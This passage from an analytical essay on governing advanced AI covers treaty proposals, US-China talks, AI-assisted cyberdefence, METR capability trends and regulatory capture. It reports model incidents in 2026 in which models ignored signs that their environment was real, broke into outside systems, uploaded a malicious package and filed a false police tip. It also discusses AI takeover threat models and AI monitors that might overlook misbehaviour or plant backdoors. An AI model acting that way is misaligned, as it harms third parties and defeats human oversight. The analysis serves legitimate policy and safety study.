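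Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Members would have to agree to extend the agreement, so a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse. By contrast, the draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and its limits stay in place until both powers agree to relax them. This is safer if the danger remains, but it allows one power to prolong the halt after the danger has passed.

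Finke would let a country leave after four months' notice, instead of the draft's twelve. He worries that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The shorter period protects members against outsiders, but gives them less time to respond if a member leaves to build superintelligence.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

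When Scher and colleagues published their draft, they wrote that the political will for it did not exist. They therefore sketched six stages through which governments might build up to it:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on vital services, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
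3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They bring the full agreement into force.
5. Researchers and governments use the halt to solve alignment and prepare society.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

The US and China have taken a few of the early steps, though not in this order. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Some analysts thought this agreement might matter more than the summit's trade deals, according to *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026).

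The channel resembles one measure in the second stage, and it could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But the terms quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not require either country to disclose or limit a training run. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". Negotiators of a ban on superintelligence would need to settle that difference, since the American term now covers all AI. The next exchange was due in November, but that month's Shenzhen summit ended without a new agreement on advanced technology.

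Wider diplomacy has produced discussion but no limits on AI development. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, both of which cover only non-military matters. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

Governments have since become more worried. In September 2026, several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and world leaders at the UN called for better coordination and a more careful pace. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but said the situation required practical solutions. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive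 self-improvement*, wanted immediate pressure on companies to restrict the use of AI to build better AI.

Some people want to go straight to a prohibition. In late 2025, tens of thousands signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should not wait for another warning. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent work on international rules. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence. Such a law would not stop developers in other countries, but a US ban would give China better evidence that the United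 States was willing to restrain its own companies.

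## How AI could strengthen the institutions that manage its risks

Laws and treaties on AI create a lot of work for officials, from reading developers' safety reports to searching for hidden chips. AI could do some of this work and also make the world harder to attack. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, used a similar idea to argue against pivotal acts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*.

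Christiano agrees that powerful AI could well take control from humanity permanently, but he thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger without any single decisive action. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an uncontrolled AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy means easy opportunities, such as poorly secured computers to hijack or profitable work that nobody is doing yet. If safe AI systems have already secured the computers and taken the work, an uncontrolled system of similar ability has fewer ways to grow.

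Christiano also objects that a developer powerful enough to stop all its rivals could dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see such a developer as a threat to their existence.

### Research and demonstrations

Christiano expects AI to become useful for research gradually. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. Anthropic's automated system for finding ways around its weapons classifiers is a modest example. That task is easy to score because each attempt either gets a forbidden answer or fails. A method for controlling a superintelligence is much harder to score, so AI might speed up work on capabilities more than on alignment.

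Suppose that, at the human pace, dangerous AI is C years away and a solution to alignment is A years away. If AI multiplies the pace of the two kinds of research by c and a, alignment comes first when

A/a < C/c, or a/c > A/C.

If A is 6 and C is 4, alignment research has to speed up more than 1.5 times as much as capabilities research to finish in time. If AI doubles the pace of both, alignment research still finishes too late, and legislators have two years to act instead of four. Developers can influence the ratio between the two speedups by deciding how much computing power their safety researchers get.

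The best recent demonstration of danger was in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find flaws in important software. Within a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

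The partners could check the results in their own code, but most outsiders could not. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Misalignment would be harder to demonstrate than a software flaw, especially if the AI behaved well during tests. Christiano himself doubts that a strong consensus will form before AI poses a serious risk.

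### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security offers the most evidence on whether AI can use up free energy. The best models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). While testing the AI model Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two Firefox versions earlier.

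Fixing flaws has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the flaws its models have found there.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
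| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Garrity counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic also counts fixes from maintainers who never answered its report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies quietly fixed in their own products.

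Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review, often because maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

This is a clear case of developers building tools faster than institutions can absorb them. The delay is shorter where an organisation controls its own code and has staff to repair it. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Checking findings more carefully also helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

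Slow repairs matter more as attackers get faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, leaving less time to fix it. Suppose attackers used to need 100 days and organisations needed 90 days to install the fix, so organisations had ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the organisations' time to 45, the organisations are exposed for 40 days, even though they now install fixes twice as fast.

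### The cost of hurried repairs

Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

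That month a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government agencies. Experts thought rushed patching was probably a major factor, and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency linked the outages to it. The exact causes of many outages remain unclear. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw no sign that the outages had a common cause or were the work of criminals. *You do increase the risk of something going wrong* (Hale, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nevertheless warned people to prepare for mass outages to become normal.

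Organisations could reduce the damage by choosing which flaws to fix first. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. AI could help predict which flaws attackers will exploit, though it could also help attackers exploit flaws that used to take too much effort.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI currently helps defenders more than attackers. The patching figures are consistent with that view if defenders can clear the backlog. Otherwise, AI will have found many weaknesses that defenders haven't fixed and that attackers with similar models can find too.

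### Helping people reach agreement

AI could also help citizens and negotiators find terms they can accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this with 5,734 people in Britain, using a system they built called the Habermas Machine.

Participants discussed divisive political questions in small groups. Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

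Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The AI's advantage over human mediators is small, but it can serve thousands of groups at once, which would be expensive with them.

A larger, less controlled trial took place later in Bowling Green, Kentucky. In early 2025, local officials asked residents what they wanted for the area's future, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the answers. About 8,000 people voted on roughly 4,000 ideas. On more than half of the ideas, at least 80% of those voting agreed.

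Such systems work best when people already agree more than they realise. They might help two governments in a coordination game, where each needs to learn that the other would accept a limit. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would still have a reason to cheat, however well written the statement. Nobody in these trials had to give up a strategic advantage, whereas an American or Chinese negotiator might.

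### Helping officials and inspectors

Public bodies can use AI to make up for small staffs. The AI Security Institute's open-source software Inspect, released in 2024, runs tests on models automatically and can use one model to grade another's answers, which lets a few researchers test many models. In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. A regulator could use a similar tool to sort companies' incident reports, but it would have to watch for companies that learned to write reports the tool would rate as harmless.

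Treaty inspectors could benefit even more from AI. It can already recognise large data centres in satellite images, and Scher suggests using it to review researchers' code. Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 research projects, ten of which break the rules, and an AI monitor flags 90% of violators and 1% of the rest. It would flag nine violators and about 100 compliant projects, so inspectors would have to examine about 109 projects instead of 10,000, though they would miss one violator. They would miss more if cheats could get a copy of the monitor and practise deceiving it.

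Both sides would have to trust an AI inspector. The host country might fear that it would be used for spying, and the other country might fear that the host had tampered with it. They could build the inspector together and run it on hardware that both had examined, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a frontier laboratory.

The tools could be misaligned too. A model that grades other models might overlook their bad behaviour, and one that repairs software might leave a backdoor. Christiano thinks people can manage this because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. The reports to cURL only partly support this, since people could identify the false alarms but needed a lot of time to do so. Christiano also suggests training AI systems to find compelling objections to one another's proposals, so that people don't have to rely on the systems being aligned.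 If an institution uses the same model to do work and to check it, the model may miss its own mistakes.

### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Someone has to build protective AI before anyone can use it, which creates a dilemma that Holden Karnofsky, cofounder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls the deployment problem. A cautious developer on the verge of very powerful AI might cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, but if it moves too slowly, a less cautious rival might cause one instead.

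Karnofsky (2022) hopes that cautious companies and governments can together contain the others. They would align and test their own systems and warn people about any dangers they found. They would share safety methods widely but guard their model weights, and make deals to avoid racing. Once their AI was safe enough, they would deploy it quickly to secure software, monitor dangerous projects and compete with misaligned systems for money and allies. Critch's AI immune system could be one result, if many parties built it.

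"Safe enough" depends on what everyone else is doing. Let R be the chance that others cause a catastrophe, e the share of that risk which a developer's AI would prevent, and r the risk that the developer's own AI adds. When the risks are small, deployment makes the world safer if

r < eR.

If R is 10% and e is 20%, the developer should deploy only if its own AI adds less than about 2%. Karnofsky warns that developers can easily convince themselves that their own systems are the safe ones. The danger grows with several developers, because the one that most underestimates its own risk will probably deploy first.

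Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him. He rejected the common view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where they all want to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, many developers race because they want to, and assurances from rivals would not stop them. Cautious developers would then depend more on containment. Even so, he put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 50% if people remained reckless.

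### Whether good AI can stop bad AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safe AI in some people's hands would protect the world from dangerous AI elsewhere. In a passage quoted by the commenter Max Ra, he lists "asymmetric advantages" of out-of-control AGIs: they can steal, lie, and start wars or pandemics, and they do not have to reconcile the wishes of many people.

Byrnes developed the argument in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). Careful owners may not trust their own AI enough to let it act freely, and they have to obey laws and respect other people's property. If the best defence required changing millions of computers without their owners' permission, a responsible company would refuse. This also limits Christiano's idea of free energy. A safe AI can take a job before a dangerous one does, but it will not blackmail people,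 so that opportunity stays open to a dangerous AI.

Attackers also need only one success. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the serious flaws in a system, and an attacker finds 20 of those flaws at random. The chance that at least one is still unfixed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If defenders fix 99%, the chance falls to 18%.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends layered defences, which can do much better. If an attack has to pass three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 2%. In practice, a skilled attacker may find a single weakness that defeats all three.

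The same essay also argues that a misaligned AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may act before it is strong enough to win. Defenders would then face weaker attacks first and could learn from them. Christiano expects AI abilities to grow gradually, so defenders would have useful systems before anyone has an overwhelmingly powerful one. Both arguments fail if a single system suddenly gets far ahead.

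In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, so solving alignment would not stop a vicious owner from ordering an attack. If such systems spread widely, somebody may eventually give that order. Herd therefore thinks the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before it spreads, even if the attempt is risky. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond to the threat of one, but a government might itself be one of the first groups to control AGI.

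Defence is also harder outside computing. A company can update millions of computers overnight, but even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to make, test and deliver it while an engineered virus spread.

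## Whether collective processes can move fast enough

Making and delivering a vaccine takes months, and negotiating a treaty usually takes years. A pivotal process has to finish before some developer builds an AI that causes a catastrophe, so its chances of success depend on how fast AI advances as well as how fast governments and companies act.

### How fast AI is improving

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

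At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would double 10 times in three years. That would multiply it by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, taking it from 27 hours to nearly 14 years of full-time work.

A model with a time horizon a thousand times as long is not necessarily a thousand times as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Models do worse on messier work. In one of METR's newer tests, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*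 (2026).

Equal multiples of a time horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Danger also depends on particular abilities, such as evading monitoring or designing a weapon, and on the safeguards in place when a model acquires them. A model's time horizon could double several times without the model acquiring such an ability, and a small further improvement could then provide one.

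ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR's time horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given time horizon by only about four months.

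Data on real work pose a bigger challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with what AI accomplishes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work improved as fast as benchmark scores, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam argues that real work is improving much more slowly, in which case the delay keeps growing. He had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

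### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR found rapid acceleration at Anthropic after its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. The true figure could plausibly be between 1.5 and 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

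Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, according to The News International, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The companies may be at different stages or measuring different things. Epoch AI found acceleration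 mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and this acceleration may not extend to the judgment research also requires.

OpenAI also expects such bottlenecks, and predicts in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress will lag behind its measures of how much researchers use AI. It still aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, about 15 months from now.

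Estimates of the time left differ accordingly. Christiano, who argued in 2022 that people could reduce the danger without a pivotal act, said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. Naam's data point to a longer wait. In February, before most of this year's evidence on acceleration appeared, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

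### How long collective action has taken

| Measure | Start | Effect | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied company policy | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework, September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish theirs, December 2023 and May 2024 | 3 to 8 months | 1 to 2 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic first discloses that its models entered real systems, July 2026 | Deadline for companies to hire auditors, December 2026 | 5 months | 1 |
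| California's SB 53 | A legislator introduces the earlier, vetoed bill, February 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 23 months | 6 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission proposes the law, April 2021 | Duties begin for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 51 months | 14 |
| Montreal Protocol | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis, 1974 | The treaty takes effect, January 1989 | 14½ years | 48 |
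| Chemical Weapons Convention | Negotiators in Geneva form a working group on a ban, 1980 | The treaty takes effect, April 1997 | 17 years | 57 |

The starting points are not strictly comparable. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, and the EU's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. The table counts a process as having taken effect when a duty begins, even if the danger continues. The last column expresses each duration as a number of METR doubling times, but the trend may not last for 57 doublings.

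The first three measures would fit within Christiano's three years, but they are also the weakest. A company can rewrite its own framework, the accord carries no penalties, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a model. The treaties bound whole countries, which had to give up weapons or profitable products and accept restrictions that their rivals might evade. Much of the extra time probably went into settling those conflicts, so greater urgency alone would be unlikely to get a halt to frontier AI agreed as quickly as a voluntary accord.

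Members of the Montreal Protocol, however, can tighten its limits by a decision that normally takes effect in six months, less than two doublings. If governments set up an AI treaty with weak limits and a similar procedure, they could strengthen it much faster than they could negotiate a new one, though they would still have to agree on each change.

### Ways to act sooner

Drafting a text in advance saves some time. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents, and it took effect that October. Negotiators could build on guidelines that experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written. But notifying other countries is a light obligation, and a treaty with general duties on the safety of nuclear power plants took effect only in 1996.

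A better first draft would have shortened only part of the EU AI Act's delay. The law came into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could not fine developers of those models until a year after that. Legislators could shorten those two years for developers that already follow similar rules voluntarily.

With an automatic trigger, the parties agree beforehand on what will follow, so they needn't negotiate again when danger appears, but somebody must notice the danger in time. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning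 threshold by mid-July, nearly four months before the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. At METR's rate, four months is slightly more than one doubling. A government that relied on the company's announcement would have lost that time, so a trigger works better if outside assessors can see the private data and report directly to officials.

Starting with a few countries also helps speed up agreement. In July 1963, after discussing a ban since 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It took effect that October. They finished quickly partly because they left out underground tests, which had caused years of argument over inspections. France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere. For AI, the United States and China could take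 a similar shortcut by first limiting whatever they could verify most easily, such as very large training runs. The limits would not cover smaller runs or developers in other countries at first.

The same history shows that a temporary halt can give negotiators time without producing an agreement. The three powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but they still had no treaty when the Soviet Union resumed nearly three years later, in September 1961. A halt to frontier training could likewise give diplomats time, provided it covered enough developers. Anthropic's six-week delay is about 6% of the time California needed for its law, and it did not bind anyone else. Slowing development without stopping it also helps. If every frontier developer halved its pace, 23 months would contain about three doublings instead of six.

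Emergency powers are the fastest of these tools, since one official can act before everyone has agreed. The 30-day emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be useful against a sudden advance in training methods. They would be much less useful if the dangerous project belonged to one of the two countries, because that country could refuse to extend them.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

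Advocates of a pivotal process often hope that a warning will make governments move faster, and events in 2026 tested this hope. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

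The American government reacted quickly compared with the cases in the table. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, which included a clause on hacking, 61 days after Anthropic's first disclosure. The incidents were probably not the only cause of the accord, since Amodei and others were also calling for a slowdown. But Cruz blocked Warner's bill on the day of the signing, and by early December the incidents had led to promises of monitoring and audits but no new federal law.

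The companies were not especially quick either. On 9 October, ten weeks after its first disclosure, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Officials cannot begin to respond to an incident until the company notices it and tells somebody.

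The incidents were easier to treat as a testing problem because the damage was small and a configuration error was simpler to fix than the models' willingness to ignore warning signs. A disaster might produce stronger rules, as Chernobyl eventually did, but people can't count on surviving the first disaster caused by a much more capable AI.

### What haste costs

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. California chose to wait. Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The extra year, more than three doublings at METR's current rate, helped produce a weaker law that more of the industry could accept.

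Collective processes often move fast by leaving people out, which makes the result easier to reject. The president and the heads of six companies agreed to the White House Accord without a vote in Congress, so other developers and later governments have little reason to feel bound by it. The 2023 executive order on AI was also quick because it needed no vote in Congress, and the next president rescinded it less than 15 months later. If two great powers imposed a restriction on all other countries, even more people would object that they had been left out.

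Expiry dates can reduce this problem, because an official who acts before getting approval must soon win it. But with a limit as short as the draft treaty's 30 days, a power that opposes the restriction would not have to hold out for long.

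## How safeguards weaken through capture and erosion

A safeguard that takes effect in time can still fail later. Sometimes this happens openly, as when the United States reversed some of its export controls or the European Commission proposed postponing part of the AI Act. But capture and erosion can weaken a safeguard while the text of the rule stays much the same, and can undo a pivotal process without anybody voting to end it. Capture bends a rule or regulator to serve the companies it ought to restrain. Erosion gradually weakens a safeguard that formally stays in place.

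### How companies capture a regulator

AI has all three features that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make an industry prone to capture: fast-changing technology, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy as captured only if it results from industry influence and harms the public interest. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most.

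| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often in private |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what officials learn about their models |
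| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles and host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies and their owners fund politicians |

The sample was small and not random, and the counts measure how many experts were worried, not how much influence each channel had. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

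A company that sets the agenda for regulation can appear to be helping. Some interviewees worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's would set that agenda, and Anthropic's later did. Legislators got a workable law sooner, but they started from what a company had been willing to promise. OpenAI now publishes its own proposals, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose security requirements on developers, on companies that run or deploy models, and on users. These may well be good rules, but officials who start from a company's draft are less likely to think of the rules it left out.

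Officials also depend on companies for information. Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. One former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more of them.

Hiring people who understand the technology would help, but many of them come from the industry or hope to join it. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of technology companies, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have benefited it. An official who expects a job offer has a reason not to offend the likely employer, even if nobody mentions a job. A policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI institute, explains that regulators struggle to match private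 salaries, but that staff borrowed from companies bring divided loyalties along with their expertise.

Companies can also gain influence through research funding. Universities rarely have enough chips to study the largest models, so their researchers collaborate with companies that do. A company can fund people who already agree with it, without having to change anyone's mind. One interviewee recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had.

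### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The industry also spent money on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give the money to candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

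The industry was divided. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

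The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, two committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

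By late October, according to Sledge, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These defeats are weak evidence that democracies can resist capture. Many voters cared about data centres, which had become a campaign issue, but hardly anyone votes on the wording of a compute threshold. Money may also influence legislators who never face an attack advertisement, since they have seen what can happen to those who oppose the industry. Election spending was also among the channels that Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned least. Much of this spending is at least public, but some is not. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays Sledge's finding that the network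 routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have far more experience than AI regulators, but even in aviation an expert company ended up checking its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. Flying had also become much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated checks to manufacturers.

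Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly its new 737 MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each aircraft if the training was required. Because the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far, based on readings from a single sensor.

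The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA warned pilots after the first crash. An FAA analysis done before the second estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

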